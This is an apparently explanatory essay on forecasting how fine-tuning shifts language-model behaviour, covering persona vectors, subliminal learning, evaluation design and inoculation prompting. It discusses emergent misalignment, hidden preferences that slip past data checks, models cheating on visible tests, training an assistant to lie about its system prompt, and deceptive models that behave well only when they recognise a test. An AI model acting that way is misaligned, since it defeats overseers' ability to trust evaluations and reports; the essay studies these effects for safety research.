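A persona-vector score has no natural unit, so it doesn't say how often a model will misbehave. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast the rate itself. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on every training example and record its activations at the last token, in every layer.
2. Average these activations over the dataset. The result, h, is a rough summary of the data.
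3. Give the original model the test questions, and add a multiple of h to its activations as it answers.
4. Count how often the unwanted behaviour appears, and use that rate as the forecast.

In each layer, the third step replaces the activations a by

a + α·h

where α sets the strength of the simulated training. The weights never change. On Qwen3-14B the method took about 450 seconds for one dataset, compared with about 2,500 for fine-tuning and testing.

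Most of the tests used subliminal learning, for example with number sequences from a model instructed to love pandas. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in such data, even though the instructions to GPT-4o explained subliminal learning. Wang and colleagues then asked the models to name a favourite animal, leader or place. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that named the target was:

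| Target | Before training | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too low, and the forecast for New York City had the wrong direction. Over the four targets in the table, the forecasts missed by 40.5 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 46. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas also had the right direction but was far too low, at 23.2% against a measured rate of 63.4%.

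The forecasts were probably low because fine-tuning can keep strengthening a preference over thousands of small steps, whereas adding too much of h makes the model produce nonsense. In the Reagan case, the rate rose to about 20% at α = 2 and fell again at α = 3, so the method could not have reached 98.4% whatever the data contained.

The New York forecast seems to have failed because of drift. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the rate at which the model favoured New York from 75.8% to 0.8%, so almost any training would have had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on the biased data left the rate slightly higher than the ordinary data did. The method may have detected the bias correctly but missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself.

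The choice of α also makes the forecasts less impressive. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept what they call the best result, which they define in an appendix as the largest value at which the model stays coherent while showing as much of the behaviour as possible. Choosing α for the strongest effect favours forecasts of an increase. For a fair test, they would have to fix α using some datasets and then make forecasts for others.

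Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on each of four datasets. As predicted, the rate rose every time, but only by 1 to 7 percentage points. The forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, hardly better than the 4.2 points for a forecast of no change, and they ranked only two of the six pairs of datasets correctly. All the biased datasets contained only biased examples, and the researchers expect forecasting to be harder with mixed data.

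### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuning

One can train a model to simulate training instead of doing so by hand. A natural starting point is to put some of the training examples in a prompt, ask a new question, and treat the answer as a forecast of what the model would say after fine-tuning. This often works when the question resembles the examples, but tends to fail when it doesn't. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can produce emergent misalignment, but putting examples of insecure code in a prompt does not. The model may continue the pattern in the prompt without changing how it answers other questions.

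Researchers have tried to close this gap with meta-training, a second layer of training. They wrote datasets of slightly malicious advice in 100 areas, such as careers, finance and education. For example, they might fine-tune a copy of a model on bad career advice and then ask it how much money to invest. If the copy recommended putting everything into shares, that would become the correct answer in a new training set. The original model would see the career examples and the investment question in its prompt, and learn to give the copy's answer.

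The researchers used 50 areas for meta-training, which gave 2,500 pairs of training and test areas, and kept the other 50 for evaluation. A judge scored how malicious each answer was, and the researchers compared the predicted scores with the fine-tuned models' scores.

The method worked for a model with 4 billion weights. Its predictions were closer than those of the untrained model given the same examples in its prompt. They were also closer than two baselines that shuffled the answers of real fine-tuned models between areas. The shuffled answers already reflect the general effect of training on bad advice, so the model must have learned something about how particular areas affect one another.

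The method failed for a model with 0.5 billion weights, where a shuffled baseline did better. This is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears, because the subject area of the training data made almost no difference to that model's answers, so there was little to predict.

The successful test was also fairly easy, because people who have seen a few cases of emergent misalignment can guess that bad career advice will lead to bad financial advice. The researchers therefore tested preferences with no obvious connection, and a model with 14 billion weights did well on these too. Much of the spillover still made sense in hindsight. For example, a model trained to want to be an artist said it handled stress with creative activities.

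The predictions were wrong in one harder example. After fine-tuning on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Russia, a model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an overly aggressive country. With the examples in its prompt, the untrained model named Ukraine and Russia, respectively. The meta-trained model named Belgium and Montenegro.

The researchers wanted to run more tests of this kind, using historical figures, the reversal curse and other known surprises, but they could not reproduce surprising generalisation in models of up to 14 billion weights. The method may be useful for filling in a familiar pattern with little compute, but nobody has shown that it can predict a result that people would not foresee. It also requires dozens of fine-tuning runs before it can make a forecast.

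### The persona selection model

The methods so far make forecasts without explaining why one trait leads to another. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation that builds on the older idea of the assistant as one of many characters a language model can imitate. In the formal statement in *The persona selection model*, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters, and later training updates it. If a training example pairs the input x with the answer y, characters who would be likely to answer y gain probability and the others lose it:

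new probability of a character ∝ old probability × probability that the character answers y to x

To forecast how fine-tuning on a dataset will change a model's behaviour, one asks what sort of character would give the answers in it, then what else that character would do. The calculation for insecure code used this method, and a broadly malicious character ended up with 91% of the probability.

Developers could use some of the model's predictions. Suppose an assistant must keep its system prompt secret. Developers could train it to claim that it has no system prompt, or to say that it can't reveal the prompt. Both answers protect the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it will make the assistant more willing to lie in general. They also expect that adding stories about admirable AIs to an assistant's training data will improve its behaviour. They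 cite an experiment in which extra pretraining text about well-behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave better, while extra text about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse.

Persona vectors also give some support to the explanation that prompt instructions and fine-tuning both change which character a model imitates, since both can move the model along the same vector.

A weakness of forecasting a model's behaviour from the character its training data suggest is that people must guess which character that is. According to Marks and colleagues, someone who slips vulnerabilities into code might be malicious, subversive or merely sarcastic, and those characters would behave differently in other situations.

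The explanation is also hard to refute, because it can accommodate behaviour that seems to contradict it. Some models contradict themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and some comply with harmful requests after a string of meaningless text, which no ordinary character would do. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still imitating the assistant, but badly. They may be right, and they leave open whether the explanation is complete.

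Hunter and colleagues' data partly support the persona selection model. The traits they studied formed three clusters, which recurred in all three models and together accounted for about half of the variation. In one cluster, power-seeking was correlated with narcissism, flattery and claims of superintelligence. In another, care for the user was correlated positively with agreeableness and negatively with punitiveness. The third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. These clusters look somewhat like human personality types, and Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct".

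Other results count against the strong claim that the character explains everything. Supervised fine-tuning and RL had different side effects even when they targeted the same trait. A defender could answer that RL reinforces the model's own answers, which may suggest a different character than the 50 written examples do. That reply is reasonable, but it means that knowing the target trait isn't enough for a forecast.

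Cooperation is harder to explain with the persona theory. Training on cooperative answers made the models less agreeable, less caring and more punitive, although cooperation belonged to the same cluster as honesty. It is hard to think of a familiar character like this. Drift is also hard for the theory to explain, because it barely depends on which character the examples suggest. When Hunter and colleagues told Claude to base its forecasts on the theory, they were not clearly better than its forecasts without one.

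Activations from an earlier version of the experiment support the same conclusion. Hunter and colleagues compared the directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations of 24 models. If opposite traits lay at opposite ends of a personality scale, training on them should have moved the activations in opposite directions. All 276 pairs of directions pointed at least partly the same way, because a common drift made up about half of each direction. Even after the researchers removed this drift, the directions for opposite traits were no more opposed than random pairs.

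### What the model already knows

The persona explanation assumes that fine-tuning mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining. Two studies of factual knowledge tested a similar idea more directly by measuring what a model knew before fine-tuning and using that to predict what would generalise.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, taught a model new facts that depended on ones it might already have learned, such as that Paris and Munich are in Europe. They assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe, and fine-tuned the model on sentences that linked Paris and other places to their animals, without ever stating the rule. They then asked the model for Munich's animal. It could answer "crab" only by using what it had already learned about where Munich is.

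They repeated this with 70 relations, such as a company's headquarters or a town's official language, in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to read the original answer from the model's activations on the name. The probe's accuracy predicted which of the new relations would generalise, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model.

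The models' ability to state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore repeat a fact without storing it in a form that helps it learn something new. The probe's advantage remained after the researchers controlled for this recall, the size of each relation and how often the names appear in pretraining text. When the models got a new fact wrong, the probe had predicted their specific mistake more often than chance.

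These correlations are higher than any in the table of spillover forecasts, and the probe doesn't require fine-tuning the model. But the problem is much easier, because each new relation copied the structure of exactly one old relation, and Mehri and Schütze knew which one to probe. Someone fine-tuning a model on insecure code would first have to work out that the relevant knowledge is about what kind of person writes such code.

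Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, used a simpler test that needs no access to activations. Before teaching Llama-3.1-8B the identification codes of 800 medical terms, they sampled 50 answers for each term and checked whether any was right. Terms with at least one right answer took an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn, compared with 11.4 for the others.

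They also taught the model codes for 400 terms about genes and tested it on others it had not seen. The model started getting only 22 of 379 unseen terms right at any point in training. At any given stage, it was nearly 14 times as likely to start getting a term right if the original model had sometimes done so, although with so few cases the true ratio could plausibly be from 4 to 43.

This may not be generalisation in the usual sense. If the right code was already among the model's likely answers, a small random change could have put it first. Random changes can also displace a right answer, and 24 of the 43 gene codes that the model got right at the start became wrong at some point during training. Including the term in the training data protected against such losses, but latent knowledge did not.

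The easiest way for a developer to forecast a behaviour is to sample many answers from the original model and see whether the behaviour ever appears. The evidence for this method comes from models learning facts, where only one code is correct. A similar check might help predict how quickly a model will learn a propensity such as docility, but it can't show which other propensities will change as a result.

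## How to test a prediction about a trained model

Correlations between the fine-tuning forecasts described so far and the actual results range from about 0.2 to 0.9. We can't rank the methods by these figures, because each came from a different test. Some tests were easy, and in others the researchers chose a setting after seeing the results. Researchers have made the most progress in designing fair tests for forecasts of loss and benchmark scores, which are easier to measure than propensities.

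### What a fair test requires

A developer who expects that training on a set of customer-service conversations will make a model flatter its users more should write that prediction down before training starts, with a date others can check. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the method until it fits the result, as happened with the strength of simulated fine-tuning and with evolutionary explanations of learning-rate schedules.

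The forecast also needs to specify what result would make it wrong. "The model will become more flattering" would count as correct even if flattery rose by only 0.1 percentage points, or only on a few questions. A better forecast is that the share of flattering answers to 500 specified questions, scored by a specified judge, will rise by at least 3 percentage points.

A correct prediction means little if a simple rule would have done as well, so the test should compare it with baseline forecasts. The obvious baseline is "no change". For the side effects of fine-tuning, a forecast of drift is harder to beat, since it did as well as a system prompt in the study by Hunter and colleagues.

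A single run can also confirm a bad forecast by luck. Repeating runs with several seeds makes this less likely and shows how accurate a forecast could be. Suppose each result is a true effect plus random noise of constant size, and two repeats of the same set of runs correlate at r. We would then expect even a perfect forecast of the true effects to correlate at only √r with one set of runs. If r is 0.5, that limit is 0.71. In Hunter and colleagues' study, the side effects of fine-tuning correlated at 0.69 on average between pairs of models. With one run per condition, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from real differences between the models and how much from random variation between runs.

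A method that works on one family of models may depend on that family's peculiarities. Testing it on a family that wasn't used to develop it can reveal this.

When a language model is used as a judge to score answers, its scoring errors can look like side effects of training. If the judge gives friendly answers higher marks for honesty, training a model to be friendly will seem to make it more honest. Hunter and colleagues tried to prevent this by scoring every reference answer on all the other traits and replacing questions that mixed two traits. They also checked the judge's instructions against cases with known scores.

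The test cases should resemble the choices developers actually face. Emergent misalignment and the reversal curse became well known because they were surprising, so a test made up of such cases would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. Choosing only cases with obvious outcomes would make it look better than it is. Leaving out cases after seeing their results can also distort a test. Hunter and colleagues could leave out runs that barely moved the intended trait, but a developer about to start training doesn't know whether the run will be one of those.

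### How a score can mislead

A forecast can put every case in the right order and still be badly wrong about size. Suppose that a method halves every true effect:

| Dataset | True rise in flattery | Forecast rise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 1 point |
| B | 4 points | 2 points |
| C | 8 points | 4 points |
| D | 16 points | 8 points |

The rank correlation is 1, but the forecasts miss by 3.75 points on average. A developer who wants the dataset that causes the least flattery will still choose correctly, because A is lowest in both columns. A developer who accepts any rise below 10 points will approve D and get a rise of 16. Doubling the forecasts would correct them, but a developer would know to do this only after comparing the method's earlier forecasts with measured rises.

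A skill score takes size into account by comparing the error with a baseline's:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse than the baseline scores below 0. A forecast of no change would miss by 7.5 points on average here, so the halving method has a skill of 1 − 3.75/7.5 = 0.5.

Raw accuracy can also mislead when forecasts are about direction and one outcome is much more common than the others. Suppose that 70 of 100 pairs of traits don't change, 20 rise and 10 fall. A forecaster who always says "no change" is right 70% of the time without detecting a single side effect. A second forecaster correctly identifies 45 of the unchanged pairs, 15 of the rises and 7 of the falls, but is right only 67% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates for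 the three outcomes, which gives the first forecaster 33% and the second 70%. Hunter and colleagues report that models correctly predicted the direction of their own spillover 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 64% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a constant answer would be right.

Probabilities need a separate score, and a common choice is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens in 70% of cases, a forecaster who always states 90% scores 0.25 on average, while one who always states 70% scores 0.21. The score therefore penalises overconfidence even when the forecaster is right about which outcome is more likely.

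### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Scaling laws, which forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones, are the best-known earlier success. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10%, a model with a loss of 3.0 should reach 3.0 × 0.9² = 2.43 with 100 times the compute. Anyone can check this number against the finished run. But the forecast requires a series of completed small runs and covers only the loss.

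*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of single runs already under way. The study collected 682 real runs, covering pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and a mixed group that individual users had uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's loss or reward curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code, and then forecast the curve's value at eight later points.

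The forecasters were 11 language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The eight baselines included repeating the last observed value, fitting standard curves, general-purpose programs for forecasting time series, and predictors trained on earlier runs. Zhao and colleagues fixed the three main test sets before evaluating any model, and kept runs that shared part of their training history on the same side of the split between training and test data. They measured skill relative to repeating the last value. The best results were:

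| Type of run | Best language model | Curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| RL | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Hugging Face users' runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A skill of 0.70 means that the typical error was 30% of the error from repeating the last value. For RL, it was 57%.

RL was harder to predict mainly because reward curves are noisy. Suppose measurements lie 0.05 above or below a smooth trend with equal probability. A forecaster who predicts the trend perfectly will still miss each measurement by 0.05. If the trend moves by 0.5 after the last observation, repeating the old value misses by 0.5 on average, so the perfect trend forecast has a skill of 0.9. If the trend moves by only 0.1, the same forecast has a skill of 0.5. A low skill score on RL therefore doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster understands RL poorly.

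Some of the difficulty seems to come from lack of knowledge. Reading about the experiment raised Claude Opus 5's skill on RL from 0.33 to 0.43, although such information had mixed effects on loss curves. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on RL, worse than repeating the last value. A small model trained on public runs matched the best language models on loss curves, but its skill on RL fell from −0.08 to −0.64 as more runs were added to its training data.

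Scores on Hugging Face users' runs were low because these users recorded far fewer measurements. When Zhao and colleagues thinned the better-recorded curves to the same density and added similar noise, they reproduced 95% of the gap in the best score any smooth curve could reach.

Related runs must stay out of a predictor's training data when it is tested. One baseline had a skill of 0.79 when it was trained on other runs from the same experiment, but only 0.28 when it was not. Related runs are still useful for practical forecasts. Including the full curves of three similar runs from other experiments in GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. Letting models write programs and search the literature helped much less. Similarly, in the spillover study, results from the same fine-tuning on other models predicted the outcome better than Claude's reasoning did.

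To test whether language models understand the effect of a design choice, the researchers also trained 72 small models. In half of them, a code change stopped part of the network from learning after step 150, which was later than the portion of training the forecaster saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly identified the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs of runs with and without the change. Picking the run that was ahead when the forecast was made would have been right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, compared with a measured 0.116. Seed noise can't explain the measured increase, because the final losses of runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.006. But all 36 pairs involved the same code change, so they test one piece of knowledge many times. A fairer test of understanding would use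 36 different changes.

The forecasts were weakest for runs that eventually failed. Shortly before a failure, the best models gave a failing run a higher risk than a healthy one about three times in four. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, almost no method detected half the failures. The exception was a rule based on the same measurement that had been used to class many of the runs as failures.

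### Screening fine-tuning runs

A developer choosing among datasets would rather have a forecast before using 20% of the budget. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) came closer to this with more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They described each run by 24 numbers. Fourteen came from the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how predictable its text was to the model. The other ten came from the first 100 steps of training, such as how quickly and smoothly the loss fell. They then used a standard statistical method based on decision trees to predict the final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

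The design avoids two of the common errors. Each true score was an average over three seeds, and the researchers chose the 24 measurements without using the 370 test runs. The root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of forecasts were within 3 points of the true score. The RMSE was 3.50 when the forecasts used only the dataset measurements, which need no training steps on the planned run.

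The baselines were much less accurate. The best one, which used the scores of smaller models, had an RMSE of 2.11. Forecasts made by extending the early loss curve in a straight line had an RMSE of 7.43 and came within 3 points of the true score in only 32.8% of runs. These forecasts still had a correlation of 0.90 with the true scores, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee small errors.

The scores varied so widely that guessing the average for every run would have given an RMSE of about 17 points. Many runs were therefore easy to tell apart. An error of 1.47 points is small enough to reject a very bad dataset, but too large to choose reliably between two good ones that differ by half a point.

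Luo and colleagues also tested the forecasts as a screening rule. If a developer wants runs that score above 55%, going ahead only with those forecast to do so saves 58.4% of the compute and keeps 94.5% of the successful runs. At a threshold of 70%, only 2.9% of runs succeed, but the rule approves 8.8%. It keeps 84% of the successes, which implies that only about 28% of the approved runs succeed. A forecaster with small average errors can therefore be wrong about most of the cases it marks as extreme. The same would apply to forecasts of a rare harmful behaviour, so a developer would need to check their accuracy on the rare cases separately.

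### Testing on models nobody has used yet

Two versions of a model can have the same scores but respond differently to further training. Suppose the same training raises one version's score by 4 points and lowers the other's by 2. A forecast based only on current scores must be the same for both, so it will miss at least one by 3 points or more. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* and propose measuring the response directly.

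They make four copies of a model and train each for eight steps on a different artificial task, such as combining the rows of a table. After each bit of training, they measure the change in mathematics, programming, science, reading and ordinary text. One of their methods forecasts the response to new training as a weighted sum:

forecast = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃ + a₄r₄

where each r is the measured change from one of the four short tasks, and the weights a come from other model families. A second method fits an ordinary regression to the same measurements without imposing this structure.

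The researchers developed the methods on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, then froze 540 forecasts for a GLM model before training it on the real tasks. Forecasts from its current scores had an RMSE of 1.339, in units that adjust for the usual spread of results. The weighted sum reduced this to 0.624 and the regression to 0.712. The weighted sum also raised balanced accuracy on the direction of change from 0.366 to 0.754.

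Freezing the forecasts also exposed a failure of the weighted sum, which got the direction of every clear change wrong for training on science questions. The regression got them all right. Four repeats of the training gave the same directions, so the seed wasn't the cause. Liu and colleagues then chose a method for each subject using only their first three families, and froze those choices before testing a Granite model. This combination had an RMSE of 0.554, compared with 1.172 for current scores alone. If they had instead repaired the method using the GLM results and reported how well it fitted those same results, they would not have been testing a forecast.

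On Granite, however, the weighted sum predicted direction hardly better than current scores did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.657 against 0.654. A simple baseline was slightly better than the researchers' method at choosing the best of the four kinds of training for a given goal. The baseline assumed that the new model would respond as the first three families had at the same stage. It chose correctly in 43.2% of cases for GLM and 64.8% for Granite, compared with 39.5% and 63.6% for the researchers' method. Without this baseline, the method's choices would have looked like stronger evidence that the four short tasks are needed.

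### Putting human predictions on record

People can test their own judgement in the same way. In 2023 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a list of questions about an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. Each member of Turner's team had already recorded predictions, and he asked readers to post theirs before seeing what the agent did when the cheese was elsewhere. He also promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his views. Otherwise, readers could have guessed that the methods worked, because researchers are less likely to publish failures.

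When readers were asked whether a maze-solving network had a single objective that it planned for, four of them gave probabilities of 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) concluded that it had not learned a single mistaken goal. If we accept that conclusion, the person who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.64, and the two who said 10% have 0.01. But the question was whether the network planned "in some reasonable sense", so the team that wrote it also had to decide what counted as a correct answer.

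The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese 69.1% of the time, so a forecast of "always cheese" was right that often. A statistical model with four measures of distance was right in 83.3% of new mazes, a skill of about 0.46 relative to that baseline. But the model was fitted to the agent's behaviour in 8,000 other mazes, so it was not a forecast from the agent's training set-up.

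Turner had made one such forecast. He predicted that the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter as well as the number of steps, because he expected the agent to have learned a collection of habits triggered by situations that look like past successes. If training had taught the agent to earn reward quickly, only the number of steps should matter. The first analysis supported his prediction. However, a decision point further from the corner seemed to make the agent more likely to choose the cheese, and the team had expected the opposite.

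A follow-up by Peli Grietzer weakened both results. It found a correlation of 0.886 between the straight-line distance and the number of steps, which makes their effects hard to separate. Leaving out the straight-line distance slightly reduced accuracy in one batch of 10,000 runs and made no difference in another. Grietzer called the evidence for an effect of straight-line distance weak and treated the surprising effect as a statistical artefact. The cheese's closeness to the corner had the strongest influence, and one reader had given that factor a probability of 90%.

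Turner recorded another prediction about a method he had just tried on the maze agent. The team subtracted the agent's activations without cheese from those with cheese, then subtracted this difference from its activations as it moved through the maze, and the agent mostly ignored the cheese. Turner gave a 60% probability that the same method would quickly change the values of language models. Persona vectors later did something similar, which gives the prediction some support. One success at 60% doesn't tell us how reliable his probabilities are, since about six in ten such predictions should come true. He also had a hunch that he could steer the agent by changing one activation, and this worked, but he forgot to write down a probability first, so we can't score it.

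A reader suggested recording two predictions for each experiment, one for if a chosen assumption is true and one for if it is false. Someone who records only the expected result can blame a failed prediction on whichever assumption they care about least.

### From small or flawed models to large ones

Most of these tests used models far smaller than those leading companies release, and the evidence on whether their results transfer to other models is mixed. Fine-tuning had similar side effects in Hunter and colleagues' models with 9 billion and 120 billion parameters. But Luo and colleagues had to train a new predictor for each base model, and the RMSE rose to 5.02 points for a Llama model for which they had only 400 runs. When Liu and colleagues later compared their five model families, they found that the same weights did not suit every family for programming, science or reading, and the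 evidence for mathematics was inconclusive. All five families were of similar size, so even a successful transfer between them would be weak evidence about much larger models.

Size matters most when an effect depends on an ability that small models lack. Training on insecure code caused much less misalignment in weaker models, so a developer who tested only those would have underestimated the risk. It is safer to test several sizes and use the smaller models to forecast the largest one's behaviour before running it. If unsafe answers rise from 1% to 2% to 4% as models grow, a forecast that larger models will behave like the smallest was wrong twice. For cases where small models score near zero, Zhao and colleagues mention giving those models hints so that a trend appears early enough to extrapolate.

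The maze results raise a similar problem. A commenter on Grietzer's analysis thought the agent was too weak to show whether smarter systems would act on habits or pursue goals consistently, and predicted that the goal-based description would fit better as performance improved. Training a series of increasingly capable maze agents and comparing how well both descriptions fit each one could test this prediction.

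Researchers deliberately train flaws into models because naturally flawed ones are hard to find. Hunter and colleagues cite a warning that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor substitutes for more general ones. Training on a few thousand examples of a single bad habit could leave stronger and more uniform traces than the same habit would leave if it arose during ordinary training. Detecting or removing an implanted flaw is therefore only weak evidence that the same method would work on a natural one, and no evidence of how often the natural flaw occurs.

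A frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested, and Hunter and colleagues note that a deceptive model could behave well only under observation. Let q be the share of test questions that the model recognises, t its rate of bad behaviour on those, and d its rate on the others and in real use. The test then measures

(1 − q) × d + q × t

Suppose that d is 5% and t is 0. A small model that recognises 20% of the questions will show a rate of 4% on the test, and a large model that recognises 90% will show 0.5%. The large model seems eight times as safe, although both behave equally badly in deployment. A forecast of 5% for the large model, based on the small model's behaviour, would be right about deployment but would look wrong on the test.

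Developers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in deployment by adding questions from real use to a test, or by telling the model in some cases that it is being tested, and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, the test results depend on whether the model recognises the test. Matching answers don't rule this out, because the model may have recognised the test in both conditions. A forecast should therefore specify whether it is about behaviour in tests or in deployment, since evidence from tests alone can settle only forecasts about tests.

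## Training choices that have rested on partial predictions

Researchers have tested several of the regularities behind emergent misalignment and the persona explanation by changing training runs based on them. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* calls such changes training-time interventions. They are meant to alter which behaviour a model learns when several fit the training data. Most rely on a prediction of the effect's direction and a few on a ranking, and their developers have had to measure the size of the effect afterwards.

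### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In the insecure-code experiments, a model stayed mostly well behaved if the user in the training data had asked for vulnerable code for a security class. This suggests that fine-tuning changes a model's general behaviour less when the prompt already explains the answer. In October 2025 two teams published tests of inoculation prompting, a method based on this idea. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the request out when the model is in use. The method suits data in which the same examples teach something useful and something harmful, such as well-written programs that cheat on their tests.

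A toy model shows why this could work. Let the model's tendency to misbehave be

logit of the bad behaviour = w + v × (1 with the instruction, 0 without it)

where w is the general tendency and v is the effect of the instruction. Suppose w starts at −4, a rate of 1.8%, and training continues until the model shows the behaviour on 99% of training prompts, a logit of about 4.6. In ordinary fine-tuning, w has to make the whole climb. With the instruction present, v has already covered part of the distance, and gradient descent divides the rest equally between w and v.

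| Training prompt | Rate on training prompts at the start | Rate without the instruction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.8% | 99% |
| Irrelevant instruction (v = 0) | 1.8% | 57% |
| Weak request (v = 2) | 12% | 33% |
| Strong request (v = 7) | 95% | 4% |

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give much the same explanation in words: the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases. One dataset contained nothing harmful, only odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction worked there too, which suggests that the model had associated these tastes with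 malice.

The researchers also tested the explanation more directly by teaching a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then fine-tuning it on Spanish answers in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" was about as effective as an explicit request for Spanish at keeping the model from learning to speak Spanish. That instruction could only have worked through what the model had just learned about Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

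### Choosing the instruction before training

The table implies that instructions that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training should protect better during it. A developer can therefore rank instructions without training anything, by measuring how much of the behaviour each one draws out. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this rule on four tasks. The unwanted behaviours were writing programs that pass only the visible test, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, scoring restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambience, and insulting people in online debates.

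The correlation between an instruction's effect before training and its protective effect was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the insults, and 0.57 for both the mathematics and one of the two models trained on programs. The rule failed for the other programming model. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, probably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but some of them still protected it well. With two of the four instructions, this model even wrote more correct programs than it had before fine-tuning, although every program in its training data was an example of cheating.

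The rule was more useful for rejecting bad instructions than for finding the best one. In the mathematics task, every instruction that did not increase the model's agreement failed to protect it, but three that increased agreement a lot also protected it poorly. Small changes in wording mattered too. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". A developer can use the rule to shorten a list of candidates, but still has to fine-tune with several of them and compare the results.

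Inoculation also has drawbacks. Most of the instructions that worked in the mathematics task slightly lowered the model's accuracy on it. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined became more willing to misbehave when asked. Developers also have to know what they want to prevent, since the method requires them to describe it. Anthropic adds that more passes through the data sometimes weakened the protection. This also happens in the toy model, where continuing training until the behaviour appears on 99.9% of training prompts raises its rate without the strong request from 4% to 11%.

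### When the behaviour comes back

Inoculation leaves the behaviour in the model and ties it to the instruction. In the toy model, v ends up larger than it began, so anything that resembles the instruction might bring the behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the harmless facts about Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in the trigger format. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when they put the training instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought it back. A differently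 worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that one brought it back.

The same study revises the result that inspired the method. Models trained on insecure code for a security class still give almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the questions in the context of preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%. The original observation was correct for the prompts the first researchers tried, but the forecast drawn from it was too broad.

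Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in RL for its production models. RL trains a model on its own answers, so the researchers compared training on a model's own answers with training on another model's. When they repeated the inoculation prompt exactly, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Harmless variations of the prompt had no effect after training on its own answers. The advantage of training on a model's own answers also appeared in a DeepSeek model but not in Qwen3-32B, so a developer can't assume that a new model will show it.

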